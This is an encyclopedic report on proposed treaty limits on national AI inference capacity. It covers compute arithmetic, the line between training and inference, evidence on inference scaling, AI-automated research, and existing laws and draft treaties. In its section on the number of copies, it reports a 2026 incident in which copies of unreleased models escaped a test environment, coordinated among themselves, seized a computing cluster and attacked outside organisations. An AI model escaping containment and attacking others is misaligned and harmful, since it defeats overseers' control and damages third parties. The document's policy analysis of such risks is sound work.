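# Treaty limits on national AI inference capacity

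## What inference capacity is and what a limit on it would cover

A national ceiling on AI inference capacity would be an agreed limit on the computing hardware a state has available for running AI models. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, while training is the computation that creates or changes the model. No agreement in force caps any country's inference capacity, and most proposed AI treaties focus on training. How training and inference share the same machines determines what a ceiling would count and what it would miss.

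### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Its input and output text is divided into tokens, each roughly a short word. To produce one token, a computer runs through the weights once, multiplying and adding, in what is called a forward pass. The result is a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a thousand-word answer takes a thousand passes or more.

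Training uses the same pass and adds another in the opposite direction. Developers feed the model text whose continuation they know, measure how far off its prediction was, and work backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. They shift every weight slightly and repeat, often over trillions of tokens. When they stop, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

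The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on search methods for reasoning models, calls this the standard estimate. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. The European Commission (2025) gives that rule in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the same model takes 7.6 billion FLOP per token. The FLOP used to train it would therefore generate almost ten trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. The factor of three is six divided by two, so it holds for a model of this type at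 any size.

Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and largely the same chips do both. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that when a leading developer finishes training a model, the vast stock of chips that produced it becomes available to run it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number of simultaneous running copies, each working on its own task, in the millions. That number depends on how much computation each task takes. If the model reasons for longer before it answers and uses a hundred times more computation per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

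Training and inference differ physically in one way that matters for a treaty. Training works best with all the chips close together in one data centre, whereas Ord points out that a company can spread inference over many sites much more easily. A country's inference capacity therefore need not be in one place.

### Capacity and use

Capacity is a rate, like the width of a pipe. Use is what flows through the pipe in a year. The European Commission's formula for estimating training compute from hardware happens to separate the two neatly:

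C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, L is the time they run in seconds, and U is the fraction of peak speed they reach. Capacity is N times H. Multiplying capacity by L and U gives C, the amount of work in FLOP.

One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half of peak speed, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand chips would finish in about fifteen days, while a hundred chips, with a tenth of the capacity, would need five months to do the same work.

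The same arithmetic works for a country. A state with a million H100-equivalents has a capacity of 10^21 FLOP/s. At peak speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^28 operations in a year, and at half that speed they would perform half as many. An inspector could check a ceiling on capacity without knowing how heavily the chips were used, whereas a yearly quota on use would require somebody to meter them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on what outsiders can check about AI, lists the amount of computing hardware, and its allocation to training or inference, among the things that states could verify now or in the near future. The weakness of a capacity limit is that an idle chip counts as much as a busy one, so a state that keeps its hardware fully occupied gets more out of the same allowance.

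### What an agreement could limit

"Limiting compute" can mean at least five different things, and each leaves something different unrestricted.

| Object of the limit | Natural unit | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | FLOP in total | Run the finished model on any number of chips |
| The speed of one AI system | FLOP/s while it runs | Run many systems side by side |
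| The size of one facility | Chips or FLOP/s at one site | Build more sites |
| A country's total | FLOP/s across all sites | Divide the hardware among models and sites as it likes |
| World chip production | Chips per year | Collect a large share of what the factories make |

This report is about limits on a country's total inference capacity. These are easy to confuse with other limits on AI, partly because the names are used loosely. In Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the "cap" is a ban on developing any AI system above a threshold, not a limit on how much compute a state, or the world, may own.

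Training runs have had most of the attention, for a practical reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft treaty, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. It explains that limiting what a model can do would be preferable, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, while operations are fairly easy to define and measure. Some proposals cover the other objects in the table. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements. Two include caps on chip production, and two include restrictions on the rate at which a chip may compute. A ceiling on each country's total is not among the kinds of measure listed. The paper puts the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million, a rough indication of the stock that states would be dividing.

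Arms control is a closer model for such a ceiling than most AI proposals are. The notes to the superintelligence draft describe a US–Soviet agreement that barred each side from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers. The agreement limited what each state had in place, regardless of how the state used it.

Nothing comparable exists for computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what chip-based controls can do, found that international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed domestic computing thresholds in the EU, the United Kingdom and a since-revoked American executive order, and found that all of them apply only to training.

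The United States and China have held talks on AI, but about matters other than limits on inference capacity. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same report describes American limits on the chips China may buy, but those are export controls that the United States imposes unilaterally. The nearest thing yet to a limit on a country's total capacity was also a unilateral export control, an American rule of January 2025.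 *U.S. Moves to Expand AI Export Restrictions* gives its initial cap for a middle tier of countries as roughly 32,000 H100s' worth of chips. The United States dropped the rule that May.

### Two hard cases

A ceiling on inference capacity seems to depend on being able to tell inference from training. This is often easy, as when a model answers a customer (inference) or learns from a fixed library of text (training). But two routine practices in AI development run inference for the purpose of training.

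One is reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the recent gains in reasoning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop. The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the model generates several attempts at each. A checker scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Because the model has changed, the old attempts are mostly of no further use, so the updated model has to generate new ones at every step.

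Generating text takes up much of the time in each training step. Earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected put the share at about 70%, 85% and over 90%; their own, on shorter answers, came to 49% and 58%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a small project that taught two models to reason in Cantonese, shows that the share depends strongly on output length. In a brief first stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the main stage, as the chains of reasoning grew longer, it took 81% and 87%. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers used 1,697 chip-hours, against 327 for all other training of the two models. On these figures, generating text took roughly two thirds of the chip-hours used to train the models.

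How much of reinforcement learning counts as inference also depends on the unit. Suppose the developer trains once on every token the model generates. Generation takes two FLOP per weight per token and the training pass takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. Yet it can take most of the time. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up the process, explains that a model writes one token after another, so the chip must keep reloading weights from memory. Memory speed then limits the rate of generation, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. A treaty would therefore count a quarter of such a run as inference if it measured operations, but could count nine tenths if it measured chip-hours.

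To tell whether a model is generating text for training or for customers, an inspector would have to look at how the work fits into a larger process, because the forward pass is the same in both. Gholipour and colleagues stress that generation for training runs on the same software engines that serve customers but "is not ordinary serving". For instance, the slowest attempts hold up the whole training step, and the probabilities that the engine records have to match those in the training computation.

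The other hard case is synthetic data, text that a model writes for its successor to learn from. Ord describes how a developer might have a strong model write large numbers of proofs and computer programs, keep the correct ones, and add them to the next model's training data. The process can also repeat. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, played 25,000 games against itself, running its network thousands of times in the search for good moves. The developers then trained the network to predict what the search had found and repeated the process, so nearly all of the network's training data came from running it.

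EU law has already had to draw a line between training and inference. For the most capable models, the AI Act counts all computation meant to enhance a model before its release, including synthetic data generation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts as training. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count the computation behind it, since the data may be impossible to tell from other public text. Discarded data from failed experiments need not count either. The same operations on the same chips may or may not count as training, depending on whether somebody published the output or whether an experiment worked. That is tolerable for a company estimating its own total within the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow, but it would be a poor basis for inspecting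 a rival state, especially since output can be turned to training later. A company can store the answers its model gives to customers this year and train on them next year.

A ceiling on hardware avoids most of this. If every AI chip in the country counts toward the total, it doesn't matter whether a chip is serving customers, generating attempts at mathematics problems or writing text for a successor model. But the ceiling then restricts training too, since the same chips can do either. States that wanted to exclude training hardware from the total, or limit it separately, would again have to distinguish training from inference. They would also need a way to detect conversion, which is the switching of hardware declared for inference to training.

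## The case for limiting the running of models as well as their training

The case for a national ceiling on inference capacity is that the harm a model can do depends heavily on how it is run after training, which a treaty limiting only training would not control. A state can get more out of a weak model by using more computation on each task, and the effect of a finished model depends on how many copies are running. AI systems also now do much of the research behind their successors, which takes chips even when no large training run is under way. This argument draws heavily on Ord, though he does not propose a national ceiling himself.

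### Spending more on each task

A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which software picks the best. Ord draws on earlier studies suggesting that ten times the inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times the pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. His rule of thumb counts both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

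effective orders = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with ten thousand times the usual inference. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. Its developer would have kept to the superintelligence draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, yet the system would perform like a model trained with about sixty times the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes a systemic risk.

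The example's weak point is the size of the jump in computation. Ord acknowledges that returns to extra inference level off, so a GPT-4-class model given 100,000 times its usual computation might be unable to use most of it. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Ord also points out that companies keep raising the point at which this happens. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

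The gains from longer reasoning can be large before they plateau. Ord's essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* separates two effects of teaching a model to reason. On hard mathematics problems, the model gained 6 percentage points with answers of the same length, and another 28 when it reasoned up to thirty times as long. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the improvement. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a model may use more computation because it has taken on a bigger job, just as a person would take more hours. It counts only a rise in the model's cost relative to a human's as inference scaling. This objection weakens the claim that inference is replacing training more than it weakens the case for a ceiling, since bigger jobs also need chips.

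During a fellowship at the institute behind the superintelligence draft, Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with around 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, although a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. Either figure is compatible with Ord's rule, which implies 1.4.

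The exchange is probably more favourable than this when measured in chips. A model trained with less computation is usually smaller, so it takes less computation to generate each token. If developers divide extra training computation evenly between a larger model and more text, as Ord describes, a model trained with ten times the computation is about three times the size. Generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only four or five times the computation.

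Ruiloba Portilla also found a plateau in every half-year of model releases, though on most tests it moved outwards over time. At any number of tokens, models with more training scored higher. He concludes that extra inference does not make training thresholds completely ineffective. But his data are sparse, cover mostly questions with checkable answers, and leave out repeated sampling with filtering, one of the main ways of using extra inference.

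The most controlled measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain across six models from exceeding the usual token budget, or the top of its range where it varies. The last column uses simple division to put increases of very different sizes on one scale.

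| Test | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
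| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only twelve problems. The scoring was also generous, because a task with a right-or-wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was correct. Even so, the differences between fields are too large to be noise. Medical advice hardly improved with six hundred times the tokens, while mathematics was still improving for most of the newer models when the token budget ran out. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still gaining at 50 million tokens per attempt. Those models found out whether each attempt had succeeded, as a real attacker often would, since a break-in either works or fails.

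On this evidence, a state could use extra inference to make up for roughly one order of magnitude less training compute, at least on some tasks. It is much less certain that inference could make up for the nearly three orders of magnitude in Ord's example.

Even a solid substitution effect would not by itself justify a national ceiling, because amplifying a model on a few tasks takes so little hardware. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.6 trillion tokens takes just under 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary thousand-token answer from that model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with ten thousand times the inference takes 2 × 10^18. A thousand H100s running at only 5% of peak speed could finish one such task every forty seconds, or more than two thousand a day, and no plausible national ceiling would be as low as a thousand chips. Ord's revision makes a related point about misuse, which is that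 somebody who wants a few excellent answers, for instance about acquiring a biological weapon, has more models to choose from if inference can raise their performance. A ceiling could not prevent such small-scale use, but it could stop a state from running a model this intensively on millions of tasks at once.

### The number of copies

Ord calls the number of copies of a model that can run at once a key parameter for AI governance, because it determines how much a new model can change on the day it is ready. He notes that one can equally think in terms of speed. A hundred copies at a tenth of human speed and ten copies at human speed both do ten human-days of work per day. For a given model and effort per task, inference capacity limits that total.

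The number of model calls matters most for activities that repeat the same task across very many targets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, mentions surveillance of whole populations and influence operations tailored to each individual. Both need a great many calls, and a government that could make only a hundredth as many would have to choose its targets. Volume matters for valuable uses too. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive security programme.

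For other dangers, the harm depends less closely on the number of copies. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describe a case from July 2026 in which copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. The copies exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared the software flaws they found. They then took over a computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Cooperation between copies made the attack possible, which supports the idea that the number of copies matters. But the attack began inside one company's tests, on a scale too small for any limit on a country's total capacity to affect.

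At the other extreme, extra copies may add little. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a large research workforce's output depends on whichever is scarcer, the workers or the methods for dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that organises teams of AI agents is one such method. The author thinks these methods have usually kept pace with the number of researchers but could fall behind if AI increased that number very quickly. In that case, a state with ten times the chips would make much less than ten times the progress, and a ceiling on inference would reduce its progress correspondingly little.

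A ceiling also limits the number of chips but not the number of model copies they can run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one standard set of AI tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 73 per year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, whose price would not affect a ceiling set in FLOP/s. Another part comes from smaller models and shorter answers, which let a state do more each year under the same ceiling.

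The argument still holds as long as some dangerous activity requires a great deal of inference capacity. The strongest candidate is AI research itself.

### AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic's report gives an unusually detailed account of how much of a leading developer's work AI already does. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a recurring test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

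Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion in 64% of cases. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. For most of 2026, people still had an advantage in choosing research directions, but carrying out the research depended increasingly on computing power.

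In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

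Research done by AI models can undermine a limit on training. Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a state uses its remaining chips to run AI researchers that look for better training methods. If they find a way to get the same performance from a tenth of the computation, a legal run at 10^24 FLOP produces what once took 10^25. A model can also write better training text for its successor, in the kind of loop that produced AlphaGo Zero. Ruiloba Portilla considers this loop the harder threat to training thresholds. He could not observe it in public data, but its preconditions, cheap inference and smaller models, are in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a legal ban on dangerous research, but enforcing the ban requires somebody to detect the research. A ceiling on inference capacity would reduce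 the capacity for such research whether or not anybody detected it.

How strong a brake that would be depends on an unresolved dispute. AI research uses computing in two ways: to run the AI researchers, which is inference, and to run the experiments they design, which often involve training. If experiments are the scarce input, extra researchers soon have nothing to do. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, examines this objection with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, it reads:

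R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L the amount of research labour and K the computing for experiments, each set to 1 at the start. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and when it is negative, a shortage of either limits the pace of research. If ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and R approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. The note gives a figure of about 30, which means that even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software would improve only about 30 times faster.

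Economists do not know the value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing and labour replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, each readily replaces the other. But when they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, they found that neither is much use without the other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) traces the disagreement to whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to think they do. Much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale, and small experiments may not reveal them.

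The case for limiting inference capacity depends on whether AI researchers can take the place of experiments. If they can, inference capacity drives progress directly and the case is strong. If they cannot, it would be enough to limit the computing available for experiments and training, and chips that serve customers would matter only because a state might convert them to those uses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 as part of a scenario of very rapid progress, points to the second possibility. It projects that the leading company will spend only 5–10% of its computing on running its AI researchers, against 35% on their experiments and 20% on generating training data.

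Freezing the number of chips might not stop an acceleration either. In the feared "software intelligence explosion," AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware. Progress speeds up if a quantity usually called r is above 1, meaning that each advance adds enough research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but warns that the data are limited. If those estimates are right and experiments are not a bottleneck, progress would keep accelerating under a ceiling set at today's capacity. The ceiling would have to be well below that level to cause much delay.

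### Harmless uses and dangerous ones

The main argument against a national total is that it treats all uses alike. A hospital's chips count the same as a cyber command's, and a government near its limit might well cut the hospital's computing first. Fist and Khan make this complaint about a proposed American ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep new computing from helping the rest of the economy. The superintelligence draft avoids the problem by restricting large training runs and dangerous research while leaving people free to use existing AI applications.

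Ord has a different objection to counting inference. He argues that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects. Each model is either above or below the threshold, and the great majority are below it and therefore exempt. If inference also counts, the same model could be above the threshold when one person uses it intensively and below it when another asks a quick question. The rule would then regulate how models are used, which is harder.

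Ord's objection applies to a threshold that adds training and inference together for each system. A national ceiling avoids this problem because it counts chips instead of classifying systems. But for the same reason, it gives up what Ord values in training thresholds, the ability to single out a few dangerous systems and leave everything else alone.

There are also milder remedies for inference scaling. Under Ord's rule, a treaty could compensate for a hundredfold increase in inference by lowering its training limit by 1.4 orders of magnitude. In the superintelligence draft, the limit would fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the range where the draft would already require approval and oversight. The lower limit would ban many more models. Ord concludes in his revision that regulators need not abandon training thresholds, and suggests testing what models can do with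 a large inference budget. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. Neither remedy limits the number of copies or the amount of automated research.

### A limit on research computing alone

If automated research is the chief worry, a treaty could limit it and leave other inference unrestricted. The idea gained support in 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed specific limits. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. They would have to publish the results of that research and, with some exceptions, the code. About 5% would remain for making models more capable, including training, experiments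 and running AI systems that do research. As an emergency option, the group proposes temporarily requiring all computing to go to outside customers. The Institute for Progress proposes a similar shift once automated research passes a risk threshold, with chips and people moved to inference, new applications and safety work.

These plans treat inference for the public as the safe use of computing, whereas a national ceiling would limit it too. Under the AI Futures Project's shares, a country with a million H100-equivalents would have about 50,000 for capability research. Under a ceiling of a million and no other rule, it could use all of them for research, twenty times as many. To hold research to 50,000 with a ceiling alone, negotiators would have to set the ceiling at 50,000 and give up the other 95% of the country's AI computing.

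The narrower limit also has weaknesses. A company could get around it by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, or by training on its records of customer conversations, so the AI Futures Project would forbid both. Auditors would need as much access as a trusted employee to confirm that computing reported as customer service is used for that purpose. Such checks are much harder between rival states. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant share slows progress most in the early stages, when a delay is least valuable. As one alternative, it suggests allowing only models at least nine months old to assist with AI research.

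A limit expressed as a share would also allow more computing for research as the country's stock grew. If the stock rose tenfold, 5% of it would come to 500,000 H100-equivalents, half of everything the country had at the start. The rule would not stop this growth, and the rest of the stock would be available for research the day the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project compares such a stock to dry tinder, and its plan for an international agreement proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". A national ceiling would address the same danger less drastically, by keeping the stock from growing so large. The ceiling could be well above what a country needs for ordinary services, while a separate limit on research computing slowed AI development from day to day.

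## Limits on running models in existing law and proposals

None of the main laws and proposals on AI computing caps a country's total. Most of their thresholds apply to the training of a single model. One proposal also limits how fast a single AI system may run, and two would slow the growth of national totals by restricting how many chips the world makes.

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer has extra duties such as testing. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that training runs of these sizes cost roughly $10 million and $104 million. Both thresholds were written to trigger obligations without prohibiting larger models.

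Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a finished model. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the European threshold however many copies it runs for customers. The European Commission can change the threshold without a vote of the full Parliament, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but a new threshold would still measure training. The Act also exempts military AI, so it does not cover governments' most sensitive uses.

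The American order did have one threshold expressed as a rate. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, it imposed reporting duties on any single data centre with fast internal networking and a peak capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The order did not cap capacity, and it applied the threshold to each site separately, so an owner with 60,000 H100-equivalents in each of two data centres would have been below it at both. Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, and Fenwick points out that developers were learning to spread training too, which might have taken even frontier training outside the rule.

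### A speed limit for each system

The early proposals for an international "compute cap" were also about training. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that governments prohibit the development of any AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Anyone could have run a system below the cap on as many chips as they liked.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, also proposes a limit on running models. Every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems would enforce two caps. The total computation behind any model output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, which is again about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chapter *How to not build AGI* says the caps are meant to prevent runaway development of superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that caps this high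 would stop AI that could seriously disrupt society, so he adds liability and safety rules for less extreme systems.

Aguirre chose the training figure because it exceeded the computation used to train any system then in existence, and he expects to revise it as people learn how capability grows with computation. The speed figure appears to follow from the training figure. A cluster running at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would finish the largest legal training run, 10^27 FLOP, in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. His lower thresholds, above which developers would have to report, are 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. They have the same ratio, and he describes them as about 1,000 H100s computing for several months. The speed limit is therefore based on the size of a training cluster, not on an estimate of how much inference would be dangerous.

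Ordinary use is far below the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. A model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a copy writing 100 tokens a second performs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Five million such copies would have to work together as one system to reach the cap.

Whether copies of a model count as one system depends on how information passes between them. Aguirre's *Appendixes* trace each output back through every computation that could have changed it, including the work of other models, and stop where a person has significantly changed the input. Two customers' conversations therefore count separately even if the same data centre handles both, while a group of agents that read each other's work counts as a single system. The *Appendixes* also offer a shortcut, the total speed of the cluster that runs the model, and a treaty would have to choose between the two measures. Under the shortcut,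 a large commercial service could break the limit by having many unrelated customers, and its owner would have to divide it among smaller clusters.

Neither reading limits a country's total, because the proposal caps the speed of each system but not the number of systems. A state with a million H100-equivalents could legally run ten systems at the maximum speed, and if it expanded to a hundred million, it could run a thousand. Aguirre would allow an international agency to lower the cap as algorithms improve, but this would still not limit the number of systems.

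The cap would still have some effect on automated AI research. A million agents that shared their results directly would form one system, and if each performed more than 10^14 FLOP/s, that system would be illegal. A state could get around the cap by dividing the agents into separate teams and having people rework the findings that passed between them. This reworking would slow the teams, but the state could keep adding teams.

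Aguirre's proposed hardware licence is a more promising tool for limiting totals. Any fast-networked cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. That authority could ration computing across all the large clusters in a country, but the proposal intends it to enforce the limits on individual systems. Aguirre acknowledges that as chips get faster, fixed thresholds would cover smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps eventually single chips.

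He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a more centralised plan that would put all frontier AI development under one international body, but he expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

### Clusters in monitored sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would come closer to measuring a country's total capacity. Each state would have 120 days to place every chip cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s in declared facilities open to monitoring. It would also have to keep a register of these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Adding up the register would give something close to the country's total capacity, but the draft sets no limit on that total.

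The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise between three considerations. First, it makes illegal training slow. Using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level above which training would require approval, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. Second, it spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Third, inspectors have to be able to find the clusters. MIRI's researchers consider sites with 10,000 chips fairly easy to locate and those with fewer than 100 potentially quite difficult. This argues against a lower limit, though they say it might have to drop to eight. The book behind a related draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes a limit of eight as clearly safe.

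The first of these considerations does not apply to inference. Sixteen chips in each of a thousand buildings are nearly useless for training a large model, but they can serve about as many customers as 16,000 chips in one place. The agreement would partly close this gap by barring states from breaking up existing clusters to escape the rule and by having inspectors track newly made AI chips until they are installed in a declared facility. The hardware left outside the agreement would be mostly loose chips and consumer devices.

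States could keep running existing models within the declared facilities, including the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The drafters think it impossible to stop people from using these models because the weights of many of them are public. They would instead prohibit further training of such models above 10^23 FLOP.

Two provisions could nevertheless reduce how much inference a country can run. The agreement's technical body could restrict the speed of chips or the connections between them, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Owners would also have to switch off chips if inspectors could not establish what they were doing. The second provision could remove much capacity in the early years, before reliable monitoring equipment exists. The cut would shrink as inspection technology improved, so states could not negotiate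 its size in advance as they would a ceiling.

The drafters left inference otherwise unrestricted because controls on it would be more invasive and because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They write that governance would have to cover both training and inference if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development. AI already does so much of Anthropic's development work that the automation condition now seems at least partly met. By the drafters' reasoning, an agreement signed today would probably need some control on running models.

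### Limits on making chips

A limit on chip production would affect every country's capacity without requiring inspectors to distinguish training from inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chip-making countries or blocs, such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, agree on quotas and license their manufacturers accordingly. They compare this to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances, which are based on expected legitimate need, and to OPEC's coordination of oil output. They give no figure for the quotas, which governments would adjust for demand, risk and existing stockpiles. The quotas are meant to slow the growth of computing and give regulators time, as part of a broader plan to stop large training runs.

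Similarly, the MIRI agreement would let its executive council, at first just the United States and China, limit the world's annual production of AI chips by consensus. The limit would allow for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". It would also prevent a state from stockpiling enough chips to develop superintelligence soon after withdrawing from the agreement. The agreement doesn't specify a number for this limit either, and the sister text has no such provision.

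The table sets the thresholds side by side. Where a limit is a rate, the third column converts it at 10^15 FLOP/s per H100.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Applies to | Effect on running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | – | Training of one model | None on the amount |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | – | Training of one model | None on the amount |
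| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | One data centre | Reporting only |
| *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | – | Development of one system | None on the amount |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | – | Everything behind one output | Prohibited above the cap |
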